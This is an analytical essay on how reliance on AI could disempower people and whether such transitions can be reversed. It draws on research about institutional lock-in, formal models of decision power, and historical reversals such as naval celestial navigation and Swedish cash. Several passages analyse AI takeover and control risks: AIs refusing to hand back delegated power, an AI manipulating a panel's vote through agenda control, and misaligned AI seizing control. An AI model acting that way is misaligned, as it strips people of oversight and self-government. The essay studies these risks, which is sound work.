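There is evidence that influential people believe the development of AI is unavoidable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often described it that way. An Nvidia executive said the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and doubted that anyone would pause. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it had an interest in saying this, and the hearings were about developing AI, not adopting it. But such a belief can be self-fulfilling, as in Farrell and Saloner's model, where firms stay with an old standard because each doubts that the other will switch.

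Next, the insurer cuts its handlers from 200 to 20. If it withdrew the AI now, those 20 would settle 200 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,800 a day. The carmaker Ford provides real evidence for this step. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that, after Ford's AI quality controls disappointed, Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had not preserved its experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left.

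*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments could lose expertise in the same way. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, until rebuilding their expertise would mean taking money from AI systems that already seem to do the job. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. The simulations model imagined future institutions, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

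Meanwhile, garages and banks connect their own software to the insurer's and come to expect answers in seconds. Systems that run this fast can do serious damage before people are able to intervene, even with ordinary software. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The staff had the authority to stop it but couldn't find the fault fast enough.

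Finally, the last handlers who have settled claims without AI retire. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people reviewing an AI's decisions may then have to rely on more AI. This step rests mostly on argument, and the evidence on whether experienced people lose their skills is mixed. An institution also doesn't need to check every decision if it can see the results. Ford could tell from its recalls that something was wrong, and an insurer that overpays will see its costs rise. The risk is greater in work such as child protection, where a bad decision's results may take years to appear and people disagree about what a good decision would have been.

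### Why societies might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single institutions to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems could run without people. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

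In the United States, workers have received about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI did the work, that income would by default go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would produce what those owners wanted, or eventually what the AI systems themselves needed.

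States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated security forces would remove that check.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful beliefs have often spread, but a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could produce ideas and pass them to one another without depending on any human community, which would remove this limit.

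If governments made up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it leads them to think that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to correct one another. A company that earns more from AI can also spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws can help it earn more still.

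All of this could happen without an AI disobeying anyone. People might even grow richer while losing influence over where society is heading, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

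The figures on wages and spending show that economies depend on people now, but not what would happen if that dependence ended. The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Many of them are undemocratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A rich democracy that began living off AI profits would start from a similar position.

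Pensioners are another problem for the theory. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners and Norwegians live under governments whose officials, soldiers and police are people. No country has replaced these people with machines, so nobody knows whether votes would still influence a government that did.

### Counting who can settle a decision

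In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to track such a shift. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power if any one member left. The researchers would measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AIs are in them.

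In a hypothetical example of how these measures work, a city has a five-member panel that decides by majority where to build schools. Two members leave, and the city doesn't replace them. Later it gives their seats to AI systems, and then gives a third seat to another AI system.

| Panel | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Only humans | Only AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
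| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, humans are still a majority, but all three must agree to settle a decision without an AI, while the two AIs need only one human to agree with them. In the last row, the humans can't settle any decision without an AI.

Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats disenfranchisement and the arrival of AI members AI enfranchisement. They also describe agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but chooses which options people see. Suppose all five members of a panel are human, and an AI shortlists two of three possible sites for them to vote on. Three members prefer the north site to the east, four prefer the east to the west, and three prefer the west to the north. This can happen even if each member's own ranking is consistent. The AI can then make any of the three sites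 win by shortlisting it with the site it beats. Humans would still hold all five votes, so a count of who holds votes on the panel would show no change.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has only one member, social choice theorists call that member a dictator, as does *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016). The city's panel would in effect reach this state if its three AIs were copies of one model and always voted alike.

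In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back power they have given to AIs. The AIs would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated.

These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from the mathematics. A human dictator is also a single decisive coalition, and dictators have lost power. Whether the city can go back depends mainly on who can change the panel's rules. If an elected council can abolish the panel by a simple majority, the delegation is reversible in law however many AIs sit on it. When counting coalitions, it is therefore most important to examine the bodies that appoint the others.

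Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. The rate may fall because reviewers have stopped paying attention or because the AI has improved. An organisation could tell which by mixing deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

### Do legal control and obedient AI solve the problem?

Critics of these arguments can reply that people still own the companies and elect the governments, so they can take back delegated decisions whenever they want. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives this some support. It lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining advanced AI and rates how reversible each would be. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, all involving AI models or technical advances, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone could copy. It rates society's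 dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and AI companies' political influence as reversible.

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. But Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to act early, so he has little reason to play down the danger. He also points out that governments could halt the development of more powerful AI and let people keep using existing systems. A society that depends on AI would accept that kind of halt more easily, but it wouldn't give people back any decision that AI already makes.

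Powerful people may also want to keep control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that almost everyone has an interest in preventing AI from concentrating power, including most people who are powerful today, who could lose out to rivals. But a shared interest may not be enough, since the TikTok users who would have paid to be rid of the app had one too and still used it.

AI might give voters more control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines people voting directly on far more policies than they do now, using ballots with hundreds of questions that AI would help them understand. But nobody could study that many questions unaided, so the AI that explained them would have some of the agenda control that worries Moon and Boudreaux. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) instead uses social choice theory to design ways for the public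 to control AI systems collectively, though it offers its framework only as a first step.

Legal authority is also little help if the AI suddenly stops working. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues argue that service failures or geopolitical conflict could greatly worsen AI lock-in at the national level. A government that relied on a foreign supplier would keep the legal right to make its own decisions but might have nobody ready to make them. The insurer with 20 handlers would be in the same position when an outage began.

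Another reply is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people responsible for it intend, would hand decisions back when asked. If so, Boudreaux's first obstacle disappears, which matters a great deal because skilled staff are of little use if the system won't let them take over. But the software built around the AI and the lack of skilled staff would still be obstacles. Someone would also have to ask, and the insurer's managers won't do that while their rivals pay claims within the hour. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is necessary but not enough.

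### What happened when firms changed their minds

Firms can reverse automation when it fails. Ford spent three years bringing in about 350 veteran engineers, some former employees and others from suppliers, according to Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver*. These veterans now look for defects before parts reach the assembly line, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Ford then topped J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years.

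Ford kept using AI. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the engineers as complementing AI tools that also contributed to the improvement. So the ranking can't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers. Ford was also able to hire people who had kept their skills elsewhere, some of them at its suppliers. If the suppliers had replaced their engineers at the same time, three years might not have been enough.

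Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In 2025 it announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs. The staff's union challenged the cuts and said call numbers were rising. Within weeks the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. This was easy because the bank still had most of what it needed to go back to using human staff.

Both companies changed course because something had visibly gone wrong. Gradual disempowerment mainly concerns AI that does its job well, so these cases are weak evidence against it. They are better evidence about the earlier steps, since they show that competition doesn't always stop a firm from going back and that going back takes longer once people have left.

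Surveys suggest that organisations fairly often restore jobs they cut because of AI. In July 2026, the staffing company Robert Half asked American hiring managers whether their organisations had made such cuts. Among those whose organisations had, 32% said they later had to restore the same or similar jobs, according to the Ukrainian news report *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (InternetUA, 2026). About two-thirds had not done so by the time of the survey. The most common reason for restoring jobs, given by 40% of those who had, was that the work needed knowledge of the particular organisation. But 39% mentioned growing demand, which is unrelated to AI failing.

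A survey by SHL, which sells employee assessments, is harder to believe. According to the headline of Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, nearly 20% of American workers replaced by AI are being asked back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) makes clear that the figure is a share of all 1,029 Americans surveyed, whether or not AI had replaced them. Taken literally, the figure would mean that almost one in five employed Americans has lost a job to AI and then been asked back, which is implausible when only a quarter of businesses use AI.

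The answers about what returning workers want are more believable. About half wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about job security, and 40% wanted to know exactly how the employer would use AI in their role. An employer that rehires workers may therefore have to pay them more than before for the same work.

Firms can delegate work to AI and still bring in new staff. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM is tripling its graduate hiring while an AI agent answers 94% of queries to its human resources department. A firm that keeps hiring beginners has more people who could one day take work back from AI, provided it gives them some of that work to practise on.

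Governments have withdrawn automated decisions too, although the clearest case is older and involved a simple calculation instead of AI. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's benefit records with their average annual income and sent out debt notices with little human checking. The averages were often wrong for people with irregular work. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it might be unlawful, and ministers could have stopped it at any time. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until late 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. The next year it agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

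## Would advanced AI make a transition permanent or easier to undo?

Ford's return to veteran engineers and the end of Robodebt both depended on people whom automation had not replaced. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could replace those people too. But it could also do much of the work of undoing a transition, such as rewriting software and retraining staff.

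### How an institution could last for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one. They use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do, to mean any point at which an uncertain feature of the long-run future becomes much more predictable. This includes the case of a ruler who could change course at any time but never will.

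People who write a constitution can't foresee every question, so later judges have to guess what they would have said. The argument is that with AGI, the founders could instead store a mind that knows their views, and judges could consult it about each new case. Copies would protect it from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given period. If copies fail independently, a majority vote among three of them goes wrong about three times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. The institution keeping the copies would have to store them far apart, so that no single disaster could destroy them all.

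The institution also needs staff who share its goals. Human staff have other desires, and their successors may want something different. AI could do all the work, but only if its designers can make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for an institution that already dominates the world, because it would need only human-level AI and could ban competing systems. If nobody can do this even with human-level AI, they expect AI with the wrong goals to take control rather than a return to ordinary politics.

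An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. To limit this, the institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, tested state and have an unaltered original version check important decisions. If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, the institution could prevent them from hearing it, or end philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of the steps of their argument about staff and goal drift than of the rest, because they can't show that they have found every way goals might change.

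Finally, the argument depends on the institution starting with uncontested military and economic power. It could then use AI to watch anyone who might build a dangerous weapon or a rival army. Watching everyone constantly would be expensive at 2022 prices, when chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. Using that much computing power for each person watched would cost about $87,600 per person a year. Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall substantially and doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary.

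Together these steps would remove most of the usual reasons why governments fall or change:

| Cause of change | Past example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One institution dominates the world |
| Death of leaders | Soviet and Chinese policy changed with new leaders | AI doesn't age, and might stop people ageing |
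| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions run out, or can't help a rival enough |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI replaces soldiers and officials |

Removing one of the ways that rulers lose power may not extend their rule by much, because others remain, such as defeat in war. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if people didn't age.

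### From ten years to forever

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders whose power is secure for 10 years use that time to secure it for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

Longer terms alone would not make the regime permanent. Suppose each attempt to extend it has a 10% chance of failing. After ten successful attempts the regime would have lasted more than 10,000 years, but the chance of getting that far is only 35%, and the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero with each further attempt. If the chance of failure instead halves each time, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The leaders therefore have to get better at holding power faster than longer terms add to the risk of losing it.

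MacAskill's broader concern is persistent path-dependence, in which an event that could easily have gone differently affects how good the future is for about as long as civilisation lasts. For example, a regime that could design the next generation's preferences would not need to watch its citizens, because they would approve of it. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. That figure is a personal judgement, and both mechanisms rely on technology that nobody has built.

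Competition is probably the weakest point in the case for permanence. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky concedes this about an argument from his earlier essays. Technology might end ageing and natural disasters as causes of change, but rival governments would have that technology too and could still attack one another. Their rivalry might end if one of them gained a decisive lead, if they divided up territory and kept to the agreement, or if defence became much easier than attack. Karnofsky thinks any of these could happen, but is far from confident.

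Karnofsky also argues that an open society has to keep rejecting permanence, while a society that wants permanence may need only a few years to achieve it. If the chance of choosing permanence were 0.1% each year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% over 1,000 years. But the annual chance need not stay constant, and people could use the same technology to protect their freedom to change course. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes.

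### Could permanence happen without anyone planning it?

People who adopt AI one at a time don't intend to entrench anything, but a bad state can persist even when nobody supports it. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia reprints an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system but obey because they fear one another. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this an undesired dystopia, as opposed to an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest.

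If half of Alexander's society agreed to stop on the same day, the other half would probably be glad to join them. In an enforced dystopia, the rulers would try to stop people from leaving, and could use better communication and surveillance to do it. Tools that help people organise could therefore end a situation that nobody is enforcing, but might strengthen one that rulers maintain deliberately.

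When reliance on AI grows out of separate choices, it mostly persists by default, and nobody works to restore it when conditions change. Hila therefore treats such equilibria as only locally stable, so a loss of trust in AI could end them.

Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilise without much deliberate effort, but the conditions they list are demanding. No major technologies would be left to invent, people would no longer die of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no goal would give its holders much competitive advantage. Uncoordinated adoption of AI brings about none of this by itself, so it seems unlikely to produce a state that lasts for millions of years. It could easily produce one that lasts for decades, which would be permanent for many of the people living in it.

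People can also deliberately preserve a reliance on AI that nobody planned. Firms that profit from this reliance have a reason to lobby against a return to earlier arrangements. A government that wanted to entrench itself would have fewer changes to make if its police and tax offices already ran on AI.

Beliefs might narrow without a plan too. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model an AI that learns what people believe and repeats it to them. People take its answers as independent evidence, although they are partly hearing their own opinions again. With n people, the group becomes confident of something false if

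n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. People keep making accurate observations of their own, but that evidence accumulates steadily while the confidence they borrow from the AI grows exponentially.

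This trap lasts only as long as people's trust in the AI does. If they found out about the loop and trusted the AI less, so that the product fell below 1, their beliefs would return to the truth under the same equations. The longer the loop had been running, the longer recovery would take.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations between ChatGPT models and about 167,000 people, measuring how varied people's moral, political and religious ideas were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

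### Moving between computer systems

The best evidence that AI can make reversal easier comes from software. Bloomberg, the financial data company, used AI to propose changes that would move its programs off older internal tools (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, 2026). The teams that owned the programs then decided whether to accept the changes. The table shows what they had decided at least two months later.

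| Migration | Changes proposed | Accepted | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ programs | 2,039 | 34.2% | 8.1% | 57.7% |
| Python programs | 294 | 10.5% | 21.8% | 67.7% |

AI made the changes easy to produce, but people still had to review, test and install them. Teams accepted more of the C++ changes, probably in part because Bloomberg could test those automatically before anyone saw them. The migrations also had no deadline, so a company in a hurry would presumably complete more of them. Acceptance rates also understate the benefit, because in 34 of the 51 Python projects where a team rejected the AI's change, the team later did the migration itself.

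Other studies found large time savings. *SDAD* (2026) summarises a project at Google in which three developers worked on 39 migrations over a year, and participants estimated that AI roughly halved the time needed. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an upgrade of 5,359 test files in three months, where human review was again the main bottleneck.

AI does less well with complicated old programs. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had an AI agent rewrite 12 features of a shopping mall management program that had been in use for over two decades. The agent took about five minutes per feature. It reproduced 92% of the behaviour of simple features, at an average cost of $1.66, but only 47% of the behaviour of the two most complex ones, at $10.28. It had one attempt at each feature and no human correction,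 so these figures probably understate what a team working with a newer model could do.

This is good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to change computer systems, and presumably AI suppliers too. But all these projects moved to newer software. An insurer that wanted to go back to having people settle its claims would still have to find people to do the work.

AI can also give companies less reason to move off old systems. Brian Klingbeil, an executive at the IT services firm Ensono, wrote in a blog post quoted by CIO Dive that AI makes it easier for companies to stay on their old mainframes. Narayanan and Kapur warn in *Up the Stack* that AI developers are expanding beyond supplying models, which could make customers more dependent on them. A company that uses AI to leave an old system might therefore become locked in to a new supplier.

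### Recovering knowledge and skill

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* advertises a tool that can "document workflows that nobody remembers" in programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Anthropic sells the tool, so the claim needs independent support, and Corchero and colleagues' experience supports part of it. The Python code didn't show which programs people still ran or which versions of other software those programs needed, but Bloomberg's engineers could find this in records of the running systems and give it to the AI. Forgotten knowledge may be recoverable in this way if a record of it exists.

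Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it, often leaves no such record. AI can pass on some of it, as it seems to have done for the customer-support agents who learned from its suggestions. But that software drew on experts who were still working, and it could not have learned from any who had retired before someone recorded what they did.

AI tutors could help a population stuck relying on AI, since in Lambiotte's model people stop relying on it more readily if they relearn faster. The evidence that AI would speed up relearning is indirect and mixed. It comes from trials with students learning coursework or a new topic, not workers relearning a job they used to do. For future work, *Brainrot* (2026) proposes AI feedback that would strengthen users' own memory and critical thinking, and policies that encourage people to use AI less.

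### Organising a joint return

To reverse a change together, a group must first agree to do so, and AI mediators can help small groups agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system tested in Britain. Each member of a group writes an opinion, one AI model drafts possible joint statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The group sees the statement that would win a vote based on the predicted rankings, criticises it and receives a revised version. Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

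Endorsing a statement is much easier than selling a car to bring back a bus. Tessler and colleagues also present mediation for very large groups only as a possibility. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and return to the discussion, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. People would then be delegating more to AI in order to decide whether to delegate less. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, and these sceptics are probably the people most interested in reversing a transition to AI.

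Some economists expect AI agents to make agreements so easy to reach that they call the result a "Coasean Singularity", according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). The name refers to Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain their way out of many shared problems if bargaining takes little time, effort or money. Easier agreements might be enough to restore the bus route, since each former rider's agent could sign a pledge that takes effect once 49 others have signed. But agents can also interfere with each other. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a dozen agents ask for the same licence at once, the owner's agent raises the price because demand looks high, and the buyers' agents may then all refuse to pay it.

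Easier bargaining also fails in a prisoner's dilemma, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms replacing workers with AI are in one. Even effortless negotiation would not restrain them unless someone could enforce the result. AI might also enforce agreements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly design AI to enforce a compromise between them. But if AI made agreements unbreakable, it could also make a bad one permanent.

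### When leaving AI requires AI

All of these remedies use the technology that people want to rely on less, but some need it only temporarily. A worker can stop using an AI tutor after relearning the skill, and a company can stop using a migration tool once the new system works. However, an agreement that AI enforces needs AI for as long as it lasts.

How much advanced AI helps people go back to working without it depends largely on why they are going back. Translators who prefer to work unaided can use AI to retrain. Those who have to work unaided because AI has failed, or because they no longer trust it, don't have that help. Advanced AI may therefore make a voluntary return much easier while doing little for people who have no choice.

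### Does faster progress leave less time to turn back?

Suppose hospitals need six years to discover that training doctors with AI produces worse doctors, because the problem appears only when graduates work alone. If AI progress is slow, the old five-year courses are still open, and the next intake qualifies in year 11. If AI progress is fast, the old courses have been closed since year 4. Reopening them takes two years, but better AI tutors cut the training from five years to three, so the first graduates also qualify in year 11.

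In this example the two effects of speed cancel out. If reopening the courses took four years, faster progress would do more harm than good. If AI also helped the hospitals discover the problem sooner, it would do more good than harm. But discovery may be the hardest part to speed up. The losses that Strömberg and colleagues found in Chinese entrance exams took about two years to build up, and better computers would not have brought the exams forward.

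Bloomberg's figures also suggest that the speed of change depends on how quickly people accept AI's proposals. AI produced them in a few short batches, but teams accepted them at a steady rate. The same human delay slows the adoption of AI itself, which gives people more time to notice problems.

AGI could remove that brake by doing the reviewing too. MacAskill expects it to compress the development of many technologies into years or decades, so the range of possible futures could narrow quite suddenly. Finnveden and colleagues add that leaders facing such upheaval would want more stability just to keep their power and stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had paid for the necessary surveillance and enforcement, extending their rule might cost little more.

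### What would favour each case?

Several developments over the coming years would make one case or the other more convincing.

| What to watch | Favours permanence | Favours easier reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Time an organisation needs to resume a task without AI | Rises each year, even with AI tutors | Falls as retraining improves |
| Backlogs of changes that AI has proposed | Organisations let AI approve them | People learn to check them faster |
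| Large groups that agree through AI to change together | Most members soon drift back | Most members keep to the agreement |
| Control over AI that does police or government work | Only its founders can change its instructions | Voters and courts can, and sometimes do |
| Rivalry between the leading AI powers | One gains a lead that nobody can close | Several remain close competitors |

Whether a transition lasts for centuries depends most on control over government AI and rivalry between powers. The time people need to resume a task from AI will matter much sooner, and an organisation can start measuring it by switching off its AI for a day.

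## Which collective transitions have been reversed, and what did it take?

The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later started again. Swedes almost gave up cash, and since July 2026 their food shops have had to accept it. Many schools no longer let students use phones during the school day, and Amish churches removed telephones from members' houses more than a century ago. None of these groups fully restored the old practice, and how much each one restored depended heavily on what was left of it.

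### Navigating by the stars

Before satellites, a ship's navigator used a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, then worked out the ship's position from the time and a set of tables. The Global Positioning System (GPS) made this seem unnecessary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the US Naval Academy had taught celestial navigation for more than a century when it cut the full course in 1998, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006. Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015) gives 2006 as the year the Academy removed the subject, so some lessons may have continued after 1998.

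Training in celestial navigation resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015, when the Navy's most senior officer made it a requirement again. The Navy worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Arneson notes that cyberattacks aren't the most likely cause of failure, since electrical faults and broken satellites can also leave a ship without GPS. The Navy's head of training also wanted officers to understand the fundamentals, saying in a radio report carried by WCLK (2016) that electronic systems had become so easy to use that officers were getting less training.

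Enough of the old practice remained to rebuild from. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared his materials with the Naval Academy. The Naval Academy had kept its sextants, worth $1,500 each, although people had asked for them as ornaments when the course closed. The gap was also short enough that many officers who had learned the skill before 1998 must still have been serving in 2011.

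A volunteer effort to preserve celestial navigation failed. Volunteers can keep a skill alive only for their own lifetimes unless they train successors. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, set up the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep people proficient, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway told the Los Angeles Times, "the old celestial navigators all passed away".

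The Navy's return to celestial navigation was also more limited than the headlines suggested. The Academy's new lessons took three hours and, according to Ocean Navigator, taught students the theory but not how to use a sextant. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, got 26 hours, including sextant practice. Since 2015, the Navy has also required every ship at sea to complete a celestial navigation exercise each day. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that O'Donnell, an instructor at the Newport school, asked more than 1,000 students training as navigators whether they had ever done one. Fewer than half said they had, and most admitted that it was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up.

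O'Donnell and Chlaupek also showed that a crew can recover the skill if it practises. In February 2022 they took the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship, from Hawaii to California with the bridge's electronic navigation switched off. The ship was five nautical miles off its planned track on the first day, but stayed within two for the rest of the 1,800-mile voyage. The crew had prepared by plotting positions by hand on two earlier ocean crossings and checking them against GPS. Another team on board still had GPS and would have warned them if the ship strayed more than ten miles.

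The main requirement was labour. O'Donnell and Chlaupek each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the calculations alone took three or four hours a day. Few ships could spare two specialists for that in normal times. By mid-2026 the Navy had lengthened its navigators' course from five weeks to seven and ordered every ship crossing an ocean to practise, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Crews could neglect this order, as they neglected the daily exercise, unless captains check that they are practising. To make checking simple, O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest having navigators hand in the previous day's worksheet with the ship's noon report.

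### Cash in Sweden

Fifteen years ago, 40% of Swedes in a regular survey had paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. The share was 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The decline came from millions of private choices that reinforced each other. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a day and spends 500 kronor a day on handling cash, however many people use it. Each cash payment costs the shop 1.25 kronor to handle if 40% of customers pay cash, but 10 kronor if only 5% do, which gives the shop a good reason to stop accepting cash. Customers then have less reason to carry it. About one in three people who have wanted to pay cash in a shop say that a shop has refused it.

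The decline of cash shows Kahn's gap between small decisions and large ones. Almost half of those surveyed thought the decline was somewhat or very negative, although only 5% had used cash for their latest purchase. Seven in ten households said they could manage without cash. Those who said they needed it mentioned internet failures, crisis and war, so they seem to want what Weisbrod described, a service that is there when they need it. The share who viewed the decline negatively was only 36% in 2022, and the Riksbank thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have contributed to the increase.

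The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, calls cash essential in a crisis or war and advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) at home for each adult. But it also wants to ban cash purchases above 10,000 kronor in shops, to hinder criminals.

Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies in Sweden have had to take cash at staffed checkouts, as the government (2026) proposed in March. Banks must also provide enough places across the country for people to deposit cash, and businesses must be able to get change and deposit their takings, according to the Swedish parliament's summary, *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. Without these services, shops would have to accept cash they couldn't easily bank.

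The duty to accept cash has large gaps. It doesn't cover shops that have only self-service tills. The law, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), also exempts shops that can't accept cash safely or would have to close because of the expense, and it lets any shop refuse a particular payment for an acceptable reason. As cash use falls and each payment costs more to handle, more shops could qualify for the expense exemption. The Green Party's motion, published on the Riksdag's website, called for a broader duty with supervision and penalties. The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that one food shop was refusing cash despite it.

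Everyday use of cash was still falling in 2025, before the law took effect. The law doesn't require anyone to pay with cash, and aims only to keep it usable for those who want or need it. The law is too new to judge, but a system that few people use can deteriorate without many people noticing. In the summer of 2025, up to 30% of Bankomat's cash machines were out of service at times because the company had trouble taking over its own cash deliveries.

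### Phones in schools

A parent who refuses to buy a child a phone may leave that child out of the conversations everyone else is having. The TikTok experiment measured a similar problem among college students. When Bursztyn and colleagues included non-users, the average amount students would pay to remove TikTok from their campus for four weeks rose from $24 to $43. Under a joint rule, no family has to refuse alone, at least during school hours. At least 37 American states and the District of Columbia require school districts to ban or restrict phones, according to Education Week (2026).

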